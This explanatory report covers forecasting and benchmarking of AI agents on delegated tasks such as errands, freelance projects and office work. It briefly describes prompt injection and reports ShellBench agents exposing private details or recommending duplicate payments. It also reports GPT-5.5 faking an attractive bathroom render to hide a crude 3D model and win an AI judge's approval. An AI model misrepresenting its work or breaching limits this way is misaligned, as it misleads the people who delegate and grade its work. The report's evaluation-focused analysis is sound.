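# Forecasting when AI agents will reliably complete delegated tasks, and how past forecasts have fared

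## What an AI agent is and what counts as reliable delegation

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to carry out a task for a person. A task is delegated when the person gives the agent an instruction and leaves it to work until it returns a result. Writing code is the most common use so far, but during 2026 the large AI companies also released agents for office work and personal errands, such as sorting email, looking for unpaid invoices, returning a sweater and booking dinner.

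Research groups, forecasting platforms, company executives and business analysts all publish dates for when agents will do such work reliably. They disagree partly about AI and partly just about what words mean. "Agents will be able to book a restaurant by 2026" has at least four readings, and a forecaster can be right on one and wrong by years on another.

### One errand, step by step

Someone might ask an AI system to arrange dinner next week for four colleagues, at a restaurant all of them can reach, afford and eat at. A chatbot answers with text, so even if it recommends excellent restaurants, somebody still has to compare four calendars and fill in the booking form. An agent goes on to do those steps itself.

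Underneath, the chatbot and the agent can run on the same language model, which takes in text and produces text. The difference lies in the harness, the software through which a model reads files, uses tools and takes actions. The model's output can be a request for a tool, such as a search of Thursday's calendar entries. The harness runs the search and adds what it finds to the text that the model works from, and the model then produces its next request. This loop repeats until the model returns a final result or reaches a point where it needs the person. For the dinner it would go roughly like this:

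1. The agent looks through the four calendars for evenings when everybody is free.
2. It searches for restaurants and reads listings, menus and any relevant emails, dropping the places that are closed, too expensive or too far away.
3. It opens the booking page of the best candidate. If there is no table at a sensible hour, it goes back to its list and tries the next one.
4. It fills in the form and stops, so that the person can approve the booking.
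5. Once it has approval it submits the form, puts the dinner in the calendars and reports back.

Google describes its agent, Gemini Tasks (formerly Spark), as able to do all of these steps. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* lists checking calendars, suggesting slots that suit everyone and scheduling events, and states that the agent asks for confirmation before it sends messages, makes purchases or submits web forms. The reviewer in TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free* tried something close to the dinner errand. He asked for a nearby table on Saturday at around seven, with comfortable seating and vegetarian options, and had a reservation in about ten minutes. He also had a few extra reservations for the following month. His account doesn't make clear whether he had asked for those. If he hadn't, he would need to cancel them.

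An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's because the agent can act on them. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of the dinner errand built from realistic files, in which the agent has to recommend one restaurant and justify the choice. A saved listing shows a bistro as open, but an email confirms a private hire there that evening. A Thai restaurant has a table free, but at the more distant of its two branches. If a chatbot missed these details, it would give bad advice that somebody might catch before dinner, but an agent with access to the booking page could have reserved the wrong branch by then.

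### The agents people delegate to in late 2026

For private users and small businesses, the main products are Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, Anthropic's Claude Duet and Google's Gemini Tasks. They have much in common. Dots and Duet each run on their own cloud computer with their own web browser, so they can keep working after the user closes the app. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Duet followed on 21 October. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* describes it as a preview with a waiting list, open to paying subscribers in the United States. Gemini Tasks can also phone American businesses to compare prices, and can pay through Google Pay, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*, which relays reporting by The Verge. The prices below come mostly from Kiplinger,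 a US publisher of business forecasts and financial advice.

| Agent | Maker | Terms in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Meta | Free and paid plans | Kiplinger |
| Dots | OpenAI | From $100 a month | Kiplinger |
| Claude Duet | Anthropic | From $20 a month, preview only | Kiplinger, CNA |
| Gemini Tasks | Google | Free in the US, Canada, Japan, Korea, Australia and India | UA.News |

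Muse gained over 10 million users in its first six weeks, counting everyone in the US and Canada who had set it up, according to an October figure from Meta that Koc and colleagues cite. Shopping was the most common use. Setting up an app is a much smaller step than trusting it with a job.

Companies have a separate range of agents. Microsoft launched Autopilot in late September, and Google launched a workplace version of its Gemini agent in early October. Anthropic's Claude Cowork dates from January. Users give it access to a folder on their computer, and it plans and carries out work on the files there. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported that Anthropic presented it as a move from conversation to delegation. OpenAI has ChatGPT Work, for jobs such as keeping a project tracker up to date, and Presence, which gives an organisation an agent for one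 defined job. In OpenAI's example, an agent that resolves billing issues receives only the system access it needs for that job, and the company decides when a person should take over.

### Four claims that sound alike

"An agent can book a venue" might mean any of the following.

1. An agent has done it at least once (the demonstration claim).
2. An agent does it in a stated share of attempts (the rate claim).
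3. An agent does it with nobody supervising, and keeps within the limits that it was given (the autonomy claim).
4. Organisations actually hand the task over (the adoption claim).

The demonstration claim is the weakest because it needs only one success, which the presenter can choose. TechRadar's dinner reservation is enough to establish it for restaurant bookings. Isolated failures are not much more informative. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* noted that Dots stumbled a few times on stage at its launch, but those stumbles don't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

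Researchers measure success rates and compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ShellBench, for example, has 100 everyday tasks, and each model attempts each task three times at every setting. The single-attempt success rate is the share of individual attempts that pass. The all-three success rate is the share of tasks on which all three attempts pass, and it can be far lower than the single-attempt rate.

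Suppose two agents each try ten tasks three times, and each passes 18 of its 30 attempts. Both have a single-attempt success rate of 60%. The first agent passes six tasks every time and fails the other four every time, so the share of tasks it passes all three times is also 60%. The second passes eight tasks twice and two tasks once, so that share is zero. The second agent has shown that it can do all ten tasks, which is impressive in a demonstration, but its owner can't count on it for any of them. The first agent is more limited but much more useful, provided its owner knows which six tasks it can do.

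A success rate also depends on the scoring rule. In the ShellBench dinner task, the agent must name the files that support its budget and timing. An attempt that picks the right restaurant but omits one of those files fails, just like one that picks the closed bistro. Whether that is too strict depends on what the user wanted, and a reader can't judge that from the percentage alone. The rate also depends on the harness, since Koc and colleagues found that some harnesses change a model's score substantially.

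The autonomy claim also requires the agent to stay within its limits, which a high success rate doesn't guarantee. In another ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a clinic appointment. It may use a private calendar entry to choose well but must not disclose the entry in its reply. An agent can pick the right appointment and still disclose the entry, so Koc and colleagues score correctness and safety separately.

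The makers don't claim that their agents can take sensitive actions autonomously. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that Duet asks for permission before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes anything, and that it may not trade securities or move money between accounts even if the user approves. Google tells users that their own supervision is the most important protection against risks. These include prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email to make an agent that reads it do something its owner never wanted.

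Supervision comes in degrees, and it has been loosening. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list several steps. From November 2025, users of its browser agent could approve a plan once and let the agent finish without further questions. Cowork gained scheduled tasks in February 2026, and in July it began to keep working after the user had closed the laptop. Duet, which followed in October, looks for things to do without waiting for a request. These are product decisions, though. A company that removes a confirmation step has judged that the convenience is worth the risk. That judgement may be sound, but it isn't a measurement of how the agent behaves unsupervised.

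Adoption depends on more than an agent's ability. Kiplinger lists cost, security, trust, resistance from employees, and old IT systems that scatter a company's data and cause even capable agents to stall. In January Axios noted that companies were still struggling to see productivity benefits from this kind of software. Such problems can delay adoption for years after an agent is good enough. But adoption can also come before autonomy, so the four claims don't strictly build on one another. If a wrong result does little harm and takes a few seconds to check, a firm may sensibly hand over a task that the agent gets wrong one time in five.

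Suppose, for example, that an office manager books venues for a firm's team dinners. An agent first managed such a booking in 2024, succeeded nine times in ten in 2026, and needed no supervision from 2028. The firm handed the job over in 2031, when it replaced its old calendar system. A forecast that "agents will book venues by 2026" would have been right about demonstration and success rate, but two years early on autonomy and five years early on adoption.

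Those dates are invented, but the real record already covers two years, and the autonomy claim has not yet come true. In October 2024 Anthropic released an agent that could control a computer, which is what booking through an ordinary website requires. Tests at the time found it slow and unreliable, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic παρουσιάζει τον Claude, έναν AI πράκτορα ενσωματωμένο στον Chrome*. By March 2026 Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* listed restaurant reservations among the agent's tasks, for adults in the US and "with your supervision". Later that year Google made such errands available to free users, but its agent still paused for approval. In October Anthropic acknowledged that Duet was less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets.

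### How people forecast these claims

A forecast about agents usually gives a probability or a date. A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a 70% chance that some agent will pass nine in ten of the tasks on a named benchmark by the end of 2027. If no agent does, that doesn't refute the forecast, which left a 30% chance of that outcome. Such forecasts have to be judged many at a time, and the events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.

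The median of a group of forecasts is the middle one when they are put in order. If five forecasters answer 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2060, the median is 2030. The average is 2036 because the one distant answer makes it later, which is the usual reason for preferring the median. A single forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster whose median is 2030 therefore thinks there is an even chance that it takes longer, possibly much longer. Both kinds of median are easy to misread as a prediction that the event will happen in that year.

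Four kinds of forecast are in common use:

- Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve into the future, for instance the length of task that agents can complete. Research organisations make these forecasts, among them METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.
- In a written scenario, forecasters narrate one possible course of events, often month by month. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote the well-known *AI 2027*.
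- Surveys and forecasting platforms collect many people's answers to the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of experts and practised forecasters, while Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast.
- Public statements come from company executives and from analysts, as when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in January 2025 that agents might join the workforce that year.

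Trend extrapolations, scenarios and surveys tend to address different claims. A trend extrapolation is nearly always about rates, because researchers can plot benchmark results over time. Extending it to autonomy or adoption takes further assumptions. A scenario can cover all four claims in one story, which makes it vivid but also makes it hard to judge afterwards how much of it came true. Which claim a survey addresses depends on how the question is worded.

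Public statements are the least precise. "Joining the workforce" suggests adoption, but a company could cite a good demonstration as proof that it had happened. Kiplinger itself forecasts that agents have huge potential and a rocky road ahead. That is probably right, but it doesn't specify a task, rate or date, so it is hard to see what could have proved it wrong.

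## Stating a forecast so that it can be checked

A forecast needs more than a task and a date to be checkable. In Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), about 1,300 people forecast whether this would be possible through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026, and together they gave it a 75% chance. Metaculus annulled the question 20 days after opening it, so the forecast could not be judged right or wrong.

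Even without the annulment, the outcome could have been disputed. Starbucks later put an app inside ChatGPT, but according to PYMNTS's *Welcome to Vibe Ordering, ChatGPT Is Taking Your Order Now*, customers choose items there and still make the purchase inside Starbucks. If the app had arrived before the deadline, each side could have argued that it was right, because it is unclear whether this counts as ordering through an AI interface.

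Forecasters try to prevent this with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. Good criteria are hard to write. Metaculus takes more care over its questions than most people who make predictions, yet Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, estimate that it has annulled about 8% of them. For "agents will soon handle errands", the criteria have to specify the tasks, the threshold for success, the number of attempts, the supervision, the cost, the judge, the date and the source of the answer.

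### Choosing the tasks

The simplest kind of forecast is about a single errand. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, from the invitations to the cake. Everybody understands what that involves, but one errand gives only one result, and perhaps nobody will try it in public. When Cotra graded her forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she marked the party "unclear".

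A benchmark gives many results instead of one, and other people can repeat the test. But tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI, as Cotra notes of her own list. A benchmark task can also end before the errand is done. The dinner task in ShellBench ends with a written recommendation, so even a perfect score on it wouldn't show that an agent can make the booking.

A forecaster can also count real use. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made through agents. Real use is closest to what businesses care about, but it measures adoption and is weak evidence of ability. The choice of verb also matters, since *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*, from the State of AI Report, reports that agents "influenced" roughly 20% of online holiday spending in 2025, while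 the purchases they completed from start to finish were a small fraction of sales. For a forecast about ability, a benchmark is usually the best of these options.

### Where to put the success bar

In the dinner task, the user wants one restaurant for four people that evening. The agent has 180 files to work from and must write a short note with its choice, the near misses, and "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call". Koc and colleagues collected 531 attempts from different models and harnesses. How many succeeded depends on the bar:

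| What counts as success | Attempts that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The right restaurant | 522 | 98% |
| Every criterion except naming the sources | 483 | 91% |
| All nine criteria | 152 | 29% |

Nearly all of the drop comes from 331 attempts that failed only because they didn't name the required files. Are those really failures?

There is a good case that they are. The user explicitly asked for the files. Someone who delegates a job needs a quick way to check the result, and without the sources they must either trust the agent or search the 180 files again. An agent that skips this instruction might also skip one about a shellfish allergy.

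On the other hand, the four friends would have had a good dinner, unlike a group sent to the closed bistro. The pass condition is also stricter than the request, because it requires five particular records: the group chat, the travel time in the calendar, the receipts from earlier dinners, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. A competent human assistant could easily decide that only two or three of those were decisive. The result depends heavily on the harness too. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed on sources alone in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness, but in only one of nine in OpenClaw, so the failures can't be due simply to an inability to plan a dinner.

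It makes sense for a forecast about delegation to count the 331 as failures, because the agent ignored part of an instruction and left the user with more to check. But the 29% is not the rate at which agents can choose a restaurant. The dinner task is also an extreme case. Across the whole benchmark, dropping the criteria about sources raises the single-attempt success rate of the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 62.5% to 70.5%.

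A benchmark can also publish two figures. The ClawBench leaderboard, which covers everyday online tasks, shows how often an agent's final web request had the right form and how often an AI judge also accepted its content. A forecaster can use either standard, as long as they choose it before seeing the results.

### Attempts, supervision and cost

With three attempts per task, a forecaster can count a task as completed if at least one attempt succeeds, count it only if all three do, or score each attempt separately. GPT-6 Astra's ShellBench scores under these rules are 75%, 49% and 62.5%, respectively. Requiring one success is reasonable when bad results are easy to spot and discard, as with code that has good automatic tests. Requiring all three makes more sense for errands, because a successful second attempt doesn't undo a mistaken booking. The single-attempt rate is the best guide to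 what a user will get on a given day.

Supervision can mean approving every important step, approving a plan once, or seeing only the finished result. Allowing approvals matches how people use today's products, but a user who notices the wrong branch on the confirmation screen has done part of the agent's job, so the success rate then measures the user and the agent together. Banning help avoids this problem. Criteria that allow help should at least distinguish a plain yes or no from a correction.

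It is easy to leave the budget out of a forecast. In her original forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra assumed that the AI could spend about what a person would charge for the same task. She didn't expect the exact budget to matter much, because an AI would usually either fail at any realistic price or succeed very cheaply. It did matter in August, when she thought agents might manage the party, but only with more set-up and spending than anyone would want for a child's birthday. Two AI models that she used as assistants also gave different answers, one that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it and the other that it probably hadn't happened.

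Without a ceiling on spending, someone could run an agent a hundred times, pay people to pick the best result and call it a success. A fixed sum is easier to check, but a ceiling tied to what a person would be paid for the same work better shows whether delegation is worthwhile. Either should come with a limit on set-up work, which was half of Cotra's difficulty.

### Judge, date and source

Forecasters often grade their own predictions, and although they know what they meant, they also want to have been right. The State of AI Report (2026) handles this fairly well. Its team never edits a prediction after publication, prints a reason for every verdict and tells readers to be suspicious of "partial" grades. Five of its ten predictions from 2025 got that grade. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland says he kept his own entry in the 2025 survey anonymous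 on the leaderboard because he was deciding the answers.

Outside judges take more effort. For Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, two people with a $1,000 bet agreed in advance on a panel of three judges. An AI judge can grade thousands of attempts, but it makes mistakes. Koc and colleagues had people review a sample of their AI judge's decisions, and the reviewers confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. When the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six got both a pass and a fail. If a judge sometimes fails good work, even a perfect agent won't score 100%, so a forecast shouldn't use 100% as its threshold.

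The deadline needs a time zone and, more importantly, a rule about what has to happen by then, because a company might release a model in December that nobody tests until February. A strict deadline can seem harsh when a prediction comes true late. The State of AI Report predicted in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model and marked this as a miss a year later, but the prediction later came true. Its team still defends the strictness, and rightly, since people can keep saying "not yet" about a prediction with no deadline. Someone who is sure of the direction but not the timing can give probabilities for several deadlines.

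The last choice is the source that settles the answer. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) compares disputes across 529,408 betting markets. Traders disputed 0.15% of markets settled by a sports official's result, 0.66% of those that relied on the market's description alone, and 1.01% of those with no identifiable source. Questions about sports results are also simpler than most, so the source probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

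Even when a question names its data source, it may be impossible to resolve. Of 100 questions that Bosse and colleagues had an expert check by hand, three needed annulling because the data wasn't available, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. Naming a source also doesn't fix unclear criteria. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on Iran in which traders agreed that the rescue operation for an F-15E fighter jet didn't meet the contract's terms, and pushed the price close to zero. The market then resolved against them, more because they had misjudged the ruling than because they had misjudged the event.

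### One forecast in full

Here is a forecast about everyday personal tasks that makes all eight choices.

> There is a 40% chance that by the end of 31 December 2027 (UTC) an AI agent will have passed at least 75 of the 100 tasks in the November 2026 version of ShellBench on three attempts out of three. The agent must be one model in one harness at one effort setting, and the public must be able to buy or download both. It makes exactly three attempts at each task, and all 300 count. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, including those on safety and on naming sources, as judged by ShellBench's own grading procedure. During an attempt nobody may answer the agent's questions, approve its steps or correct it. Nobody may adapt the harness to individual tasks. The average attempt must cost at most $5 at public list prices, excluding grading. The result must come from ShellBench's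 maintainers, or from another organisation that runs all 100 tasks with their permission. The runs must finish by the deadline, and the result must be public by 31 January 2028. If the maintainers revise the benchmark, results on the new version count only if they also rerun an agent from November 2026 on it and the share of tasks that agent passes on all three attempts changes by no more than five percentage points. The forecast comes true as soon as a qualifying result appears, even if the benchmark is later revised or withdrawn. It is void if the maintainers withdraw the benchmark before a qualifying result appears, or if nobody publishes a result that counts for any model released after June 2027. In all other cases without a qualifying result, it is false.

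The 40% is invented, and a serious figure would need evidence about trends. The threshold of 75 leaves some room for the judge's mistakes and is well above the best all-three rate so far, which is 54.7% for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, averaged over three effort settings. The most expensive combination that Koc and colleagues tested cost $1.94 an attempt, less than half the $5 ceiling.

Rule 7 is the weakest part. The maintainers have marked only 20 of the tasks for public release, so outsiders depend on the maintainers for the rest. Several maintainers also work on OpenClaw, one of the harnesses in the comparison. A forecast on the 20 public tasks would be easier to check independently, but developers could train their models on those tasks.

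The rules on revision are needed because benchmarks change. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes a revision that fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in a command-line benchmark, including some whose instructions didn't match their tests. Rerunning an old agent shows whether such repairs have made the benchmark easier. The Terminal-Bench team now gives each task a version number so that it can easily regrade or rerun old attempts. Rule 8 is needed because people tend to retire a benchmark once agents do well on it, so if every withdrawal made the forecast void, it would often be void just when it had come true.

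### Wordings that nobody can grade

Some words undo all this work:

- "May", "might" and "could" fit any outcome. An event with a 1% chance may happen, and if it doesn't, the forecast was still correct. A probability fixes this.
- "Materially", "meaningful" and "significant" need a number or a named judge. One prediction in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) was that agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" from start to finish. Three groups reported discoveries, but there was no broad agreement on their significance, and the verdict was "partial".
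- "Join", as in Altman's January 2025 remark about agents and the workforce, describes no particular event. A vague verb doesn't reliably protect the speaker, either. A year later, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) listed it among failed predictions, in the much stronger form that "fully autonomous" AIs would enter the workforce.
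- "Regularly" and "reliably" need a rate. James Grugett, who had to settle Manifold's *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, chose yes but conceded that one could "make the case for either".
- A label alone is worse still. One of the State of AI Report's open predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

Numbers don't always make a forecast checkable. Another open prediction in that list is that an agent that has worked for customers for a month will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, even though nobody has upgraded its model. This has a threshold and a time limit, but it doesn't specify which agent, which tasks or who measures. With thousands of agents at work, one will probably meet the threshold on some set of tasks by luck.

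### A spread of dates

The forecast above gives one probability for one deadline. To say *when* something will happen, a forecaster should spread the probability over many dates. For the same ShellBench result, the spread might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Period | Chance that it first happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 40% | 40% |
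| 2028 | 25% | 65% |
| 2029 | 10% | 75% |
| 2030 | 5% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 60% chance that the event doesn't happen by the end of that year. The median, the date by which the cumulative chance reaches 50%, is about May 2028. A forecaster can give both dates without contradiction.

The most likely date for an event often comes before the median date, because the event can't happen before today but could take decades or never happen. The chance that it never happens also makes an average date meaningless, because "never" has no date to average. The median still works as long as that chance is below 50%.

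People need to know how likely a forecaster thinks different years are, as well as the median. Suppose another forecaster also has a median of May 2028 but gives only a 5% chance for 2027. A company deciding whether to hire staff for next year should treat the two forecasts very differently, but couldn't tell them apart by their medians. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The two medians don't show how likely he thought 2027 was, before or after the change.

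Publishing a full table is best, but a median date with one earlier and one later date gives much of the same information. Metaculus shows a median with a range around it for questions about dates, and Cotra gives the 20th and 80th percentiles along with her medians for quantities such as revenue. For the table above, the three dates would be mid-2027, May 2028 and the end of 2030.

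## Measuring how often agents complete delegated tasks today

A forecast of when agents will reach a given success rate has to start from their current rate, which varies widely between 2026 tests. The best agents complete about 16% of the projects in one test, 62% of the errands in another and 82% of the professional tasks in a third. Starting from the wrong rate can make the forecast wrong by years, even if it predicts the pace of progress correctly.

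### Everyday errands

ShellBench, the source of the dinner task, is the newest of these tests and the closest to what private users ask agents to do. Koc and colleagues began with 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. They used software to group similar requests and gave samples from the 250 largest groups to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The model rejected 17 groups as incoherent and wrote a short scenario for each of the others. Developers then turned scenarios into tasks with realistic files and simulated apps. Two people checked each set of files, and two senior reviewers had to independently accept each finished task.

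*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks. The requests are short (the median is 43 words), but the agent typically has 188 files to search. Most tasks also contain a trap, such as outdated records, similar-looking accounts, conflicting information or malicious instructions. Ninety tasks have a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Code tests grade the other ten.

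In November 2026 the team ran 12 models in five harnesses at three effort levels, which control how much a model reasons. Each combination attempted every task three times. One model couldn't run in one harness without changes to the harness, which left 53,100 attempts. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over harnesses and effort levels.

| Model | Attempts that passed | Attempts that failed a safety criterion | Estimated cost per attempt |
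|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 16.2% | $0.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 20.6% | $0.01 |

With only 100 tasks, a gap of one percentage point between the three leaders doesn't show which is best. The difference in cost is much clearer. The 62.5% is an average over good and bad set-ups. The best single combination, Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code at high effort, passed 67.3% of attempts. Luck probably raised that score slightly, since it is the highest of 177, but a forecast about the best agent that anyone can use should still start nearer to 67% than to 62%.

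### Correct work that breaks a limit

More than half of ShellBench's 721 criteria concern safety, meaning whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step. Across all models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one of these. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Other attempts exposed private details or offered an appointment that clashed with a family pickup.

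Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed on safety. These failures are worrying for people who delegate tasks, because anyone who checks only whether the answer is right would miss them.

The 15.7% counts omissions as well as harmful actions. Among the tasks marked for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails, as does one that leaves the child waiting. Koc and colleagues judge that omission alone is enough to fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group. Attempts that produce no files also fail, and excluding them lowers Gemini 4 Carbon's safety failure rate from 20.6% to 15.8%.

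An AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, made nearly all of these decisions. It opened the files that the agent had created or changed and graded one criterion at a time, without seeing a reference answer. People checked 278 of its decisions without knowing its verdicts and agreed with it on 89.9% of them.

The judge's overall failure rate on safety may be about right, even though many of its individual verdicts are wrong. In a sample of its safety verdicts, people confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. However, passes are far more common than fails. Out of 1,000 safety criteria, the judge passes about 940 and fails 60. If the sample is representative, about 34 of those passes and 25 of those fails are wrong, so the errors roughly cancel out in the total. These estimates are very rough because they are based on only ten errors.

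The accuracy of the 62.5% is harder to judge because people checked individual criteria and never whole attempts. They overturned about 6% of the passes they checked. A typical attempt has to pass seven or eight criteria, so the share of successful attempts with at least one doubtful pass is probably well above 6%. Wrong passes can make the 62.5% too high, but criteria wrongly marked as failed can also make it too low.

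GPT-6.1 Sol is both the judge and one of the models being judged. It might favour work that resembles its own, although it ranked itself third. An automated review of each task's difficulty and fairness included trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. If the review screened out tasks that these two models found easy, both would score lower than on a fresh sample of errands. Koc and colleagues mention combining judges from several developers as an alternative, which would address the possible favouritism but not the effect of the screening.

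### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on much longer and more varied work. It uses 240 past projects, selected from 550 that were collected mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

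Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass this test. The team tried detailed rubrics first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence about how well people agree on borderline work, because almost all of the work at launch was clearly bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. Borderline work will become more common as agents improve, and the team expects agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

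At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. The professionals had charged $1,720 for those six and $143,991 for the whole set, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheap projects. Across all agents tested, judges found poor quality in 46% of submissions and missing parts in 36%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

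By February 2026 the best rate was still about 4%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Fable 5's score has also been reported as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. The 16.1% matches 35 successes out of 218 and the 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so the evaluators most likely finished the other 22 projects later and accepted three of them. Scale Labs, which co-developed the benchmark, lists 15.80% on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, and the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) repeated 15.8% on 29 July. The 15.8% is the better figure to use, though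 with 240 projects, chance alone could still move it by four or five percentage points in either direction.

The figure is also from July. Scale Labs' table for that month doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Fable 5.2, the three leaders on ShellBench, so the best rate in December is probably higher.

Better models account for only part of the rise since launch. Agents originally had an hour and $30 per project, with little of the relevant software installed. By summer they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. A second agent also acted as a demanding client, and the first revised its work until this critic was satisfied or the money ran out. More time and software didn't help much on their own, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored only 3.75%. The critic may have mattered more, and rerunning an older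 model in the new set-up would show how much.

This matters for forecasting the trend, because researchers can go from one hour to 24 hours only once, and a forecaster who projects the whole rise forward assumes they will keep finding improvements of that size. It doesn't matter for a forecast about what agents can do today, since a customer could use the same set-up.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. It calibrated the AI judge on earlier models to accept about 3% of their work, as people had. But the AI judge was far too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, though its actual 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D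 file and look around, which AI models still do badly.

ShellBench's scores aren't necessarily two or three times too high as well, because its judge answers narrow questions, mostly about text, and people agreed with it fairly well. But the judge for the Remote Labor Index also looked accurate until it graded newer models. An AI judge therefore needs to be checked against people again for every generation of agents. Otherwise, part of the apparent trend may come from changes in how often the judge wrongly passes agents' work.

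### Office work

The 82% score is from APEX-Agents, a test by the data company Mercor. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). In one task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, with an unrelated client's files mixed in with the relevant ones. A typical task takes an expert about two hours. Experts also write the grading rubrics, which an AI judge applies.

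The best single-attempt success rate at launch in January 2026 was 24.0%, for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% by February. Mercor later reported 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and, in its latest scores, 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures can't safely be treated as one trend, because the 24% and the 82% may come from different tasks. The original benchmark had 480 tasks, but Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists 240 for the leaderboard. In September Mercor (2026) also introduced a revised version, APEX-Agents 1.1, on which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all four runs on 56.3% of tasks. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test, provides an outside check on one figure in between. It gives Gemini 3.5 Flash 47.1%, close to Mercor's figure. Its best result is 59.1%, for Qwen4 Max.

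Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* also advertises more than 50,000 tasks for sale from the same network of experts. A model trained on similar tasks could do better on APEX-Agents than on a bank's own work, even if it has never seen the test. ShellBench has a milder version of this problem because Parsewave, one of the companies behind it, uses the same method to build training tasks for leading AI developers.

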